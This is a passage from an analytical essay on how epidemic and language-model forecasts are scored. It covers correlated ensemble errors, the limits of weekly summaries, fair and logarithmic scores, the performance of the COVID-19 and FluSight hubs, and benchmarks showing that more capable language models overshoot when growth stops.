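times that of one model. With $\rho = 0.6$, this is 0.84 for four models and 0.78 for 28, and it can never fall below 0.77. With no correlation, 28 models would bring it down to 0.19. (Dudley and Eisenberg's own illustration divides the error by 28 instead of by its square root, which greatly exaggerates what independence could achieve.)

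Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to reward models that add new information, even if those models are somewhat less accurate individually. Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity, whether they measured it by type of model or by the distance between predictions. These positions are compatible, because models of different types can share data and therefore errors, and two predictions can be far apart just because one of them is bad. Becker and colleagues also had few combinations of a single model type, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

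For spikes, shared errors matter more than the method of combining. If the models in the earlier example all predict the spike or all miss it, the chance of any warning stays at 20% under every method, however many models there are. Something close to this happened in Australia when the Omicron BA.1 variant arrived. The mechanistic models didn't account for how much less protection vaccines gave against it, and the pooled forecast of the surge was first too low and then too high. Six months later, genetic data showed that the BA.5 variant was spreading faster than its predecessors. After the teams added this to their models, the pool predicted a rise that no averaging of the earlier forecasts could have predicted. Reported cases were still falling at the time, but they rose later that month.

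### Why averaging curves week by week hides the peak

A summary computed separately for each week can hide a large peak that every model or run predicts. In the earlier five-week example, suppose five runs each put the spike of 100 in a different week. Every run reaches 100, but the median for each week is 10 and the mean is 28. A weekly linear pool keeps the 20% chance of 100 in each week but loses the information that every run has exactly one peak.

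Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, make the same point with an imaginary island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Their simulated epidemics differ only in their starting date. Each peaks at more than 4,000 infections, but the day-by-day summary suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000.

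The problem also appeared in Denmark's official COVID-19 projections, where Juul and colleagues examined 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions. In a scenario without social distancing, 67% of the curves peaked above the 75th percentile for that day. In two milder scenarios, the figures were 54% and 38%. Some excess over 25% is unavoidable, because a curve's highest point is likely to be high for its date. The daily percentiles are correct for anyone asking how many patients will arrive on 1 August, but they mislead a reader who takes the top of the shaded band as a forecast of the peak.

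Juul and colleagues propose summarising whole curves instead. One method works as follows:

1. Draw a random group of curves, such as 50 of the 500, and mark the area between the lowest and highest of them on each day.
2. Give a point to every curve that lies entirely inside that area.
3. Repeat this 100 times, then shade the area covered by the half of the curves with the most points.

Because the method keeps or drops each curve as a whole, the shaded area includes the peaks of the central curves. However, a curve with an unusual shape gets few points, so the summary may drop a curve that contains a sudden surge. If the reader cares about peak height, ranking the curves by that height avoids this problem.

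A simpler option is to count the curves in which a particular scenario occurs. If half of them have at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row, the estimated chance of that is 50%. In the Danish simulations, the chance of 400 or more a day for 40 days was less than 1%.

Counting scenarios requires forecasters to submit whole curves. Moss and colleagues pooled 2,000 simulated curves from each model, so they could read off the size and date of the peak. They could also tell the Victorian government how likely cases were to fall below its thresholds for easing restrictions by a given date. A hub that collects only quantiles for each week can't recover any of this, because weekly quantiles don't show which high values belong to the same curve.

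### Small ensembles and fair scores

An ensemble of runs from a single model can miss a rare event because it has too few runs. If each of 20 independent runs has a 2% chance of showing the event, there is a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) that none of them does. A forecaster who reports the share of runs that show the event as her probability will then report 0%, even though the model is right about the risk. Twenty runs without the event are weak evidence of safety, since there would still be a 5% chance of that result if each run had a 14% chance of showing the event.

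The ordinary Brier score penalises this sampling noise. If each of a model's $m$ runs shows the event with its true probability $q$, the share of runs showing it has an expected score of $q(1-q)(1+1/m)$. With 20 runs and a 2% risk, that is 0.0206, which is worse than the 0.0200 for "never". A perfect model needs at least 50 runs to beat "never" at this risk. ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events* describes a similar case, where an event happens 1% of the time and the 50-member ensembles with the best average score never forecast it.

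Fair scores correct for this. Ferro showed in 2014 that the usual Brier score and CRPS for ensembles are unfair, in the sense that they don't give the best expected score to runs that behave like draws from the same distribution as the outcome. If $k$ of $m$ runs show the event, the fair Brier score is

$$\Big(\frac km - y\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m-1}\,\frac km\Big(1-\frac km\Big).$$

The second term estimates the penalty for having only $m$ runs. Suppose one run in 20 shows the event. If nothing happens, the ordinary score is 0.0025 and the correction is also 0.0025, so the fair score is zero, the same as for an ensemble in which no run shows the event. If the event happens, the fair score is 0.90, compared with 1 for the ensemble with no such run. On average, the perfect model now scores 0.0196 and beats "never" with two or more runs.

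The correction estimates how well a model would score with unlimited runs. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses it to compare weather ensembles of different sizes, because the larger one would otherwise have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its model. But someone who must act on 20 runs has only the noisy share of those runs that predict the event, not the probability that unlimited runs would give. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoring package scoringrules, therefore treats the runs as the forecast by default. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, does the same when scoring forecasts of events such as temperatures above the 99.9th percentile.

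Developers also train weather models on fair scores, because the ordinary CRPS of a small ensemble rewards overconfidence. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the correction for the CRPS relies on the members being independent draws from one distribution. Without that condition, the fair Brier score can rate an ensemble above a perfect model. If exactly one of 20 runs is made to show the event in every forecast, the expected fair score at a 2% risk is $0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.018$, which is better than the perfect model's 0.0196. A hub therefore shouldn't apply the correction to a handful of separate models, because they are not random draws from a common distribution.

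## How have epidemic forecasts fared when cases surged?

Most models that forecast COVID-19 cases for US states did worse than a baseline centred on the last weekly count, and they were least reliable when cases were changing fastest. Forecasts of deaths did better, because reported cases gave some warning of the deaths that would follow.

### How a forecast hub works

Teams in a forecast hub predict the same quantities each week, in the same format. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues describe the format used by the European COVID-19 hub. Teams forecast the number of cases or deaths in each of the next four weeks. For each week they give 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, which form a median and 11 prediction intervals. The hub combines the teams' forecasts and scores them with the WIS once the real counts are in.

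The US hub asked for only seven quantiles for cases, the highest at 97.5%, so teams could not report a surge they considered less than 2.5% likely. For example, a forecaster who saw a 98% chance of 100 cases and a 2% chance of 1,000 would have submitted the same seven numbers as one who was certain of 100.

### The US case forecasts

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts were far from independent, because about 97% were for individual counties and all of them concerned the same few waves.

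Seven of 22 models beat the hub's last-value baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. (These results don't match the claim in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline.) Only two models did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. One was the hub's ensemble, a quantile median of all the models. The other was LNQ-ens1, whose makers combined three machine-learning models and adjusted the weights by hand each week.

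LNQ-ens1 had the best overall record, and it was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But its forecasts stopped in June 2021, so its relative score can't show how it would have performed during the Delta and Omicron waves.

The other models were overconfident, some extremely so. The worst model's 95% intervals contained only 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36%. Coverage was lowest during surges. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases grew in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes across the states.

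The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated failures of this kind. The last set it posted had the worst WIS of the whole period. In most places, the reported count fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval for all four weeks.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that cases are hard to forecast because few data give earlier warning of them. Forecasters of deaths have a better early signal in recent cases, since people usually test positive before they die. Most models of deaths beat the baseline, but their forecasts gave officials less time to act on a new wave.

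### Dividing the results by epidemic phase

To find out when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases tend to grow when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

- A week was *increasing* if the reproduction number had at least a 90% probability of being above 1, and *decreasing* if it had at least a 90% probability of being below 1.
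- Uncertain weeks between two increasing periods also counted as increasing, and those between two decreasing periods as decreasing.
- Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing period were a *peak*, and weeks between a decreasing and an increasing period were a *nadir*, or low point.

They then fitted a separate regression for each model, with the logarithm of its WIS as the outcome. The regression adjusted for the number of reported cases and for how far ahead the forecast was, because the WIS tends to rise with both. Compared with the baseline's average over all phases, most models did better at peaks and nadirs and worse when cases were increasing or decreasing. Teams generally forecast too few cases during increases and too many during decreases.

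Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts got the direction of change right. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval was above the last count, meaning the team gave a rise at least a 75% chance. Such forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so growth was often about to stop by the time most teams were confident that cases would rise.

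The flat baseline scored better than most models when cases were rising or falling, although its median was wrong in both situations. Lopez and colleagues attribute its better scores entirely to its wider intervals. A model that predicts some growth with too narrow an interval can easily score worse than one that predicts no growth with a very wide interval.

#### Does this condition on the outcome?

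These phases depend on the outcome, because the label for a forecast comes from the reproduction number in the week being forecast and, for some weeks, also from what happened later. For example, nobody can know that this week is a peak until cases have fallen. Comparing models within one phase therefore brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose there were 100 cases last week, and next week's count is equally likely to be 150 or 50. One forecaster always predicts 150, and another correctly gives each number a 50% chance. The first gets a perfect CRPS of 0 when cases rise and 100 when they fall. The second scores 25 either way. A table covering only the weeks when cases rose would rank the first forecaster higher, even though the second gave the correct probabilities.

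For the same reason, forecasting too few cases during increases isn't necessarily a mistake. The perfect forecaster's prediction here has a mean of 100, which is too low whenever cases rise and too high whenever they fall. Even a team with perfect judgement would show the pattern that Lopez and colleagues found, though probably to a smaller degree.

Low coverage during surges is also partly a result of selection. If cases rise in 30% of weeks and a calibrated 95% interval misses only in those weeks, its coverage there is $1 - 0.05/0.30$, or 83%. Its coverage could fall below 50% only in a group containing less than a tenth of all forecasts, which the worst few weeks of three waves might be. I think coverage over the whole period is better evidence of overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on which weeks someone picks out afterwards.

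A model that has a better average score than another in every phase must still have a better average overall, whatever the share of each phase. The hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 both beat the baseline in all four phases, so selection can't explain their success. Scores by phase can also help a team diagnose faults in its model, such as predicting continued growth after the peak, even if they can't show that another team's model is better.

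To compare models during surges, an evaluator can group the forecasts by what was known when the teams made them. For example, forecasts made in weeks when the latest estimate of the reproduction number was above 1 are a fair group, because they include those made when growth stopped the following week.

### Two-thirds of models lost to a flat line

Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method. They measured the percentage error of single-number forecasts made four weeks ahead by 51 models from the same hub. About two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming cases would stay the same, and about a third did worse than a straight-line trend. Extending the trend was therefore the weaker baseline at four weeks, which was often long enough for a wave to turn.

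Percentage error is a poor measure here because it favours low forecasts. Suppose a count is equally likely to be 100 or 200. A forecast of 100 has an average error of 25%, and a forecast of 200 has an average error of 50%, though both have an average absolute error of 50. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. One group of models had an average error of about 1,400% in the third wave, which a few huge overshoots could easily produce.

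The measure also doesn't use the intervals, so a team could have described its uncertainty well and still have counted as a failure. Models were included if they covered at least a quarter of the dates in a period, so their averages may come from weeks of different difficulty. The result agrees with that of Lopez and colleagues but adds little independent support, because it comes from the same hub and largely the same waves.

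### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The ordinary WIS measures errors in numbers of cases, and these errors are largest when case numbers are highest. Suppose a perfect forecast is roughly normal, with a standard deviation that is always 20% of its mean. Its expected CRPS is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{\pi}$, which is about 11 when the mean is 100 cases and 1,128 when it is 10,000. One week at the peak then counts as much as 100 weeks at the low level, even though the forecasts are equally good.

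Bosse and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. In the example, the expected CRPS is then about 0.11 at either level. For a single-number forecast $\hat y$ of an outcome $y$, the score becomes

$$|\ln \hat y - \ln y|,$$

which is close to the percentage error when the error is small.

This score also measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. If a count starts at $y_0$ and grows at an average rate $r$ for $t$ weeks, it reaches $y_0e^{rt}$. A forecaster who expected a rate of $\hat r$ predicted $y_0e^{\hat r t}$. The starting value cancels when one subtracts the logarithms, leaving

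$$|\ln \hat y - \ln y| = t\,|\hat r - r|.$$

On the ordinary scale, overestimating the growth rate produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose cases rise from 100 to 400 in two weeks. A forecast of 200 implies half the true growth rate and is off by 200 cases, while a forecast of 800 implies one and a half times the true rate and is off by 400. On a natural log scale, both forecasts are off by 0.69.

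#### A missed rise and an overshoot

Forecasts can miss a rise in cases or overshoot near a peak. For example, a team might forecast that cases will stay at 100, when two weeks later there are 400. Another team might expect 15,000 cases near the peak of a wave that brings only 10,000.

| Error | Forecast | Outcome | Score in cases | Score on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rise | 100 | 400 | 300 | 1.39 |
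| Overshoot at the peak | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.41 |

Measured in cases, the overshoot is about 17 times as bad as the missed rise, but on the logarithmic scale the missed rise is more than three times as bad as the overshoot. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare should care more about the 5,000 cases, while an agency that wants early warning of a new wave should care more about the missed rise, because the 400 cases may be the start of one.

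The logarithmic scale also increases the penalty for false alarms at low counts, so it doesn't reward indiscriminate warnings. If the first team had forecast 400 and cases had stayed at 100, its score would also have been 1.39. The score remains proper because the same transformation applies every week, whatever happens.

The logarithmic scale also doesn't remove the advantage of forecasting "no change" in any one week. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of 400 cases and an 80% chance of 100. If cases stay at 100, her CRPS is 12 in cases and 0.055 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0 on both for "no change". If cases reach 400, her scores are 192 and 0.89, compared with 300 and 1.39. On both scales, her expected score is better than that of "no change" only if the true chance of 400 cases is above 10%. The transformation only changes how much the week counts in the average score.

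#### What happened to the rankings

Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts that seven models from the European hub made for 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the ordinary scale, the average score of the hub's ensemble mostly rose and fell with the number of cases, and forecasts that missed a peak contributed a lot to it. In Germany, the ensemble scored very badly for predicting further increases in May 2022, when cases were already falling. Its failure to predict the rise of July 2021, when counts were low, hardly affected its score on the ordinary scale but worsened its score on the logarithmic scale considerably.

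For a single forecast, the models usually ranked in nearly the same order on both scales. Their average scores changed much more because different weeks and countries dominated the averages. The ensemble stayed in first place. The ILM-EKF model's relative score for cases improved because the logarithmic scale penalized its overpredictions less.

The hub's last-value baseline did worse on the logarithmic scale because its intervals often extended to zero, not because it missed the start of each rise. The difference between zero and 100 cases is very large in relative terms. Some models may therefore beat the baseline on this scale only because its intervals are badly shaped. A baseline with a spread based on past percentage changes would be a fairer test.

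Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and count. Adding 0.001 instead gave the smallest countries the greatest influence on the average, and adding a very large number made the scores behave almost as if there had been no transformation. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic scores alongside the ordinary ones, which seems right to me because hospitals and early-warning agencies need different things.

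The scorer must take the logarithm of the forecast and the observation before scoring, not the logarithm of the finished score. The logarithm of a CRPS is improper because it shrinks the largest penalties, which discourage overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the forecast with the best expected result under this score had a spread parameter of 0.9, when the true value was 1. Lopez and colleagues used the logarithm of the WIS as the outcome in their regressions for epidemic phases, so those regressions have the same flaw. It probably favoured the overconfident models, so it is unlikely to explain why they did badly.

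### What FluSight changed

The CDC's FluSight challenge used an improper score, the *multibin logarithmic score*, for several seasons. Teams gave probabilities to narrow ranges, or bins, of a quantity such as the percentage of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness. The score was based on the total probability given to the bin that occurred and the bins near it. This allowed an error of about half a percentage point either way for the percentage of visits, and one week for the date of the peak.

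The tolerance was meant to give credit for near misses, but it rewards false certainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that flu has a 25% chance of peaking in week 1, 50% in week 2 and 25% in week 3. If she reports this and the peak comes in week 1, she gets credit for weeks 1 and 2, a total of 75%, and her penalty is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$. The penalty is also 0.29 if the peak comes in week 3, and zero if it comes in week 2, so her expected penalty is 0.14. If she reports 100% for week 2 instead, all three outcomes fall within the tolerance and her penalty is always zero.

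The best report can look even stranger if she is less sure. Suppose she thinks each of five weeks has a 20% chance. If she reports those chances, her expected penalty is 0.67. Her best report gives 50% to week 2, 50% to week 4 and nothing to the other three weeks, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.55. That report rules out week 3, although she considers it as likely as any other week.

Johannes Bracher pointed out in 2019 that the score was improper. Nicholas Reich and other FluSight researchers replied that it had been easier for health officials to interpret. FluSight switched to the ordinary logarithmic score for the 2019–20 season, and later to quantile forecasts of hospital admissions scored by the WIS. An organiser can still report how often forecasts came within half a point of the outcome, as long as it doesn't use that figure to rank the teams.

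#### Asking about direction and peaks

FluSight has since added separate questions about sudden change. Teams can give probabilities for five categories of change in the rate of hospital admissions: a large decrease, a decrease, little change, an increase and a large increase. They can also forecast the height and date of the season's peak.

The ranked probability score is a proper score for ordered categories. Like the CRPS, it adds up Brier scores, with one for each boundary between categories. Suppose a team gives the five categories probabilities of 5%, 10%, 60%, 15% and 10%, in the order above. If there is a large increase, the team scores 1.40, while a forecaster who was certain of little change scores 2. If there is little change, the team scores 0.10 and the other forecaster scores 0. The status-quo forecast still gets the better (lower) score most weeks, but the team's 10% warning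 now affects its score. With weekly quantiles, a reader has to infer the team's view of the trend from the position of an interval.

In a 2024 evaluation of FluSight's forecasts of admissions, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues found that six of 23 models beat the last-value baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The large peak in the second season probably made the baseline easier to beat, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better. Even the ensemble had difficulty when admissions changed quickly.

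### Tests on synthetic and historical outbreaks

Real forecasting hubs cover only a few waves, so it is hard to tell whether a model did well by skill or by chance. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) therefore simulated 324 outbreaks in a population of one million. They varied how severe the disease was, how quickly it progressed and how people's movements changed over time. They then tested how well 14 models and six ensembles forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead.

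Their phases depend on the reproduction number on the day of the forecast, so they avoid conditioning on the outcome. The best model changed from phase to phase. A statistical model that used past hospital numbers, infections and mobility ranked near the top when transmission was high, but six others beat it when transmission was low. A model of how the disease spreads, which also used mobility data, was best when transmission was minimal, but seven others beat it when transmission was high.

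On the simulated outbreaks, nearly all the models ranked ahead of a baseline that repeated the average of the past seven days. They did much worse on real COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. For forecasts 7 days ahead, 15 of the 19 models had a smaller percentage error than the baseline, but at 14 days only two did. One of them was the median ensemble, with an error of 27% compared with the baseline's 38%.

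These figures leave out the worst 5% of each model's forecasts, which may include its worst failures during surges. But they also don't account for the prediction intervals, and eight competitors had a better average rank than the baseline under the WIS at 14 days. I still take the drop from simulated to real data seriously. In the main simulations, the models received daily infection and mobility data with no errors or delays, and the leading statistical model became less accurate when Béchade and colleagues added delays or made the infection data noisier.

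In the simulations, the median ensemble's error was usually small when the models' forecasts were close together, but it was larger on average and varied widely when they were far apart. A health agency could use this disagreement on the day of the forecast to decide how much to trust the ensemble, though it wouldn't reveal an error that all the models shared.

*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,799 real outbreaks, drawn from more than a century of records on 13 diseases. Of the 11 models tested, simple neural networks were the most reliable overall, while traditional statistical methods did slightly better before the peak. That is weak evidence of skill at predicting surges, because a forecast can be labelled "before the peak" only once the outcome is known. The benchmark also leaves out outbreaks shorter than eight weeks, partly to exclude brief spikes,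 and contains few of the calm periods in which a model might raise a false alarm.

### Human forecasts of the 2022 mpox outbreak

At the start of a new outbreak, there may be too little data to fit a model, and human judgement is an obvious alternative. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, asked Metaculus users six questions within two weeks of the first reported case in London. Between May and July 2022, 442 people made 1,275 forecasts. For five of the questions they forecast numbers, such as the total cases in Canada by 1 July or the number of countries with a case by 31 July. For the sixth they forecast whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency.

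Most of the human forecasters underestimated the outbreak. Their most likely value tended to be close to the latest reported figure, as if they had started from that figure and adjusted too little. Their forecasts were combined with equal weights and compared with three simple models, which assumed no trend, a linear trend and exponential growth. The combination still beat all three models two to eight weeks ahead, on both the WIS and the absolute error of the median. At one week ahead, the no-trend model scored best.

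The combined forecast may have done well partly by accident. Metaculus asked some of the questions on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast that looks symmetrical has a long upper tail when converted to case counts. These tails often included the true number, but McAndrew and colleagues suspect that forecasters didn't intend them to be so long. The forecasts were also too wide at the lower end. One week before the Canadian question closed, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance to totals of 38 or fewer, though the true count was already 260.

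The no-trend model was a weak baseline for these questions. It treated rises and falls as equally likely, but a running total of cases almost never falls, so the model put about half of its probability on practically impossible outcomes. A fairer baseline would have allowed only increases. All five numerical questions also concerned a single outbreak that kept growing. Forecasts with long upper tails would have scored much worse if mpox had died out in June, as someone forecasting in May could reasonably have expected.

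On the emergency question, the median forecast was 39% three weeks before the declaration and 40% one week before it. The 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 1 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One event isn't enough to tell whether 40% was too low, but evidently little happened in those two weeks to change the forecasters' minds.

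## What do yes/no scores miss when rapid growth stops?

A yes/no score measures how well a forecaster judged the chance of passing one level, but not how far above that level her forecast went. When rapid growth stops, forecasting too high a value can be a much larger error than misjudging that chance. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that leaving out this larger error can reverse a comparison of language models. On quantities that tend to grow quickly and then fall, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse CRPS, even when both scores came from the same forecasts.

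### How one threshold hides an overshoot

Suppose weekly cases have climbed to 1,000. They have an 80% chance of staying there and a 20% chance of reaching 3,000. The yes/no question is whether they will exceed 2,000. These are the expected scores of three forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score | CRPS | CRPS of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for certain | 0.20 | 400 | 0.220 |
| 1,000 (80%) or 8,000 (20%) | 0.16 | 520 | 0.215 |
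| 1,000 (80%) or 100,000 (20%) | 0.16 | 4,200 | 0.316 |

The last two forecasts give the correct chance of exceeding 2,000, so they share the best possible Brier score. But they also give a 20% chance to counts above 3,000, which never occur. Each threshold between 3,000 and the forecast's upper value adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the CRPS, and for the third forecast that range contains 97,000 thresholds. "No change" therefore scores better than both warnings under the CRPS, but worse than the milder warning on a logarithmic scale.

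### ForecastBench and its simulated version

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of language models' forecasts. Epoch AI points out that the models can't have seen the answers to its questions in training, because nobody knows them yet. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict.

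ForecastBench converts its Brier scores into a Brier Index of $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the average score after an adjustment for difficulty. The square root makes the index improper, since for a single question it amounts to absolute error. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and says it doesn't affect the ranking. That is correct, since taking the square root of every average leaves their order unchanged.

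Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still led AI models in October 2025. That month, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave the best model's Brier score as 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. It also covers only yes/no questions.

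*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a version that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, collect taxes and fight wars. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The benchmark has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones. For example, a yes/no question may be whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and a numerical question may be how many it will have. For numerical questions, the model gives its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles.

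### The same forecasts with opposite rankings

Merrill and colleagues ran 29 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on these games and on several other kinds of data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations between capability and accuracy, which would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse.

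| Forecasts | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Game, yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Game, numerical questions, 210 turns ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Game, four quantities that often fall | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts of those four, one threshold each | Brier | +0.50 |
| Synthetic epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | CRPS | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | CRPS | −0.51 |
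| Measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.40 |

The third and fourth rows are the clearest evidence that the score causes the reversal. Merrill and colleagues used each model's five quantiles to derive the probability of exceeding the median outcome, then calculated a Brier score for that probability, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference.

The models still had little skill on yes/no questions at long range. Lee and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.264 across nine models at 210 turns, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

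The four quantities are treasury, territory, population and number of cities. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. At the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes were below the models' 10% quantiles. The number of technologies, which can't fall in this game, had a correlation of +0.22.

#### Accelerating growth and straight-line growth

The synthetic epidemics test the cause more directly. In each of 50 series, infections grow roughly exponentially until an intervention cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the rise and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead. With mid-range settings, infections grow by about 26% a day at first. Another 30 days at that rate would multiply them by about 1,100.

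For comparison, Merrill and colleagues used series that grow in a straight line, crash and then resume their trend. More capable models did better on these, and also on straight-line series that fell permanently (+0.70). A crash alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal. (The epidemic, straight-line and COVID-19 figures in the table include one small extra model. Without it they are −0.57, +0.59 and −0.49.)

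The 90% quantile accounted for most of the loss. More capable models set it higher while their 10% quantile stayed about as well calibrated, so their distributions became wider. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, where intervals are too narrow.

Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In forecasts of 100 synthetic epidemics 210 days ahead, the raw models had a median CRPS of 190 for the 70-billion version and 680 for the 405-billion version. After post-training, the medians were 230 and 23,000. On straight-line growth without a crash, all four medians were between 5 and 7. The epidemic scores also hardly differed at 16 days ahead.

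The average scores for these epidemics are meaningless. The larger post-trained model averaged about $4 \times 10^{54}$, although no simulated population exceeded one million. The medians are more useful because a few absurd forecasts have little effect on them. They suggest that the larger model's typical forecast also got worse, at least in this family of models.

#### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

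The real data covered 60 national COVID-19 series, house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues consider the house price and hyperinflation sets too small to show more than a direction. They found no clear relationship for influenza, so the reversal doesn't appear in every kind of epidemic data.

The paper's largest real dataset has 1,339 measles seasons in individual US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. It includes every season with enough data and a peak above 50 cases, regardless of severity. The capable models again did worse by CRPS, at both 16 and 20 weeks ahead.

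### How far the result holds

#### A few enormous errors

In the measles forecasts, the more capable models' worse CRPS must come from large overshoots in a minority of cases. Sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of the counts were below the models' 90% quantiles on average, so the forecasts were usually too low, and more capable models came closer to the intended 90%. These figures don't fit Merrill and colleagues' explanation of the reversal. They argue that a higher 90% quantile improves the score when growth continues but worsens it by more when growth stops, which happens more often.

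Three of the models had an average CRPS above 100,000 measles cases, compared with about 400 for the best ones. A single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to produce such an average over 1,339 series. Rank correlations limit the influence of any one model, but one absurd forecast can still determine that model's rank.

Scoring the logarithms of the counts would shrink these overshoots and could easily change the conclusion about measles. Merrill and colleagues reply that a score should measure the size of an overshoot. That is reasonable if someone will order vaccines or beds based on the forecast without checking it. But a health official would probably discard a forecast of 100 million measles cases in one state, and a moderate overshoot that looks plausible could do more harm.

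*LEAP* (2026) describes a method that combines estimates from a language model and rejects any that fall more than four standard deviations from what earlier data suggest. This rule would remove an extrapolation that runs far too high, but it could also remove a correct warning of an unprecedented surge.

#### Which scores would catch the overshoot?

Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles results are evidence against the third option. They calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from a level that 90% of counts exceeded to one that 10% exceeded, and more capable models did better at every one. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, their loss on the CRPS must come mostly from thresholds above the highest of the nine. A scorer who chose thresholds from the normal range of outcomes would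 have missed that loss.

The logarithmic score is also a poor choice for this purpose. In the earlier example, if cases stay at 1,000, it penalizes a forecast that put 20% on 8,000 as much as one that put 20% on 100,000.

#### Growth that always stops

Growth stopped in every synthetic epidemic, and Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had already stopped. Testing only on such cases brings back a form of the forecaster's dilemma, because it favours forecasters who rule out further growth. These datasets can show that capable models extrapolate too far once growth has stopped, but not how often that would make them worse forecasters in practice.

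Another control, in which growth keeps accelerating throughout the forecast period, would have helped. Merrill and colleagues left it out because they expected no correlation in such series. But models that extend growth should do well on them, and those gains might offset some of the losses elsewhere.

The game and measles data don't have this problem, so the general claim depends mainly on them. The game result is more robust. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 groups of related models, the game correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. Leaving out the three Mistral models weakened the measles correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, a correlation that could easily be due to chance.

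The game data are less extensive than they look. Merrill and colleagues count 55 worlds, while Lee and colleagues list 11. The figures agree if each game's five civilisations count separately. Across six quantities and seven horizons, that gives 2,310 questions, but a single war could affect several of them at once.

#### Reasoning, labels and newer models

Low reasoning effort probably didn't cause the reversal. Outside the game, Merrill and colleagues mostly set the models' reasoning effort to the minimum. But when they gave three of the most capable models more time to reason on 300 measles series, the CRPS at 16 weeks changed by no more than 22, from starting levels between 520 and 628. In the game, the reversal was at least as strong among the 11 models that reasoned by default.

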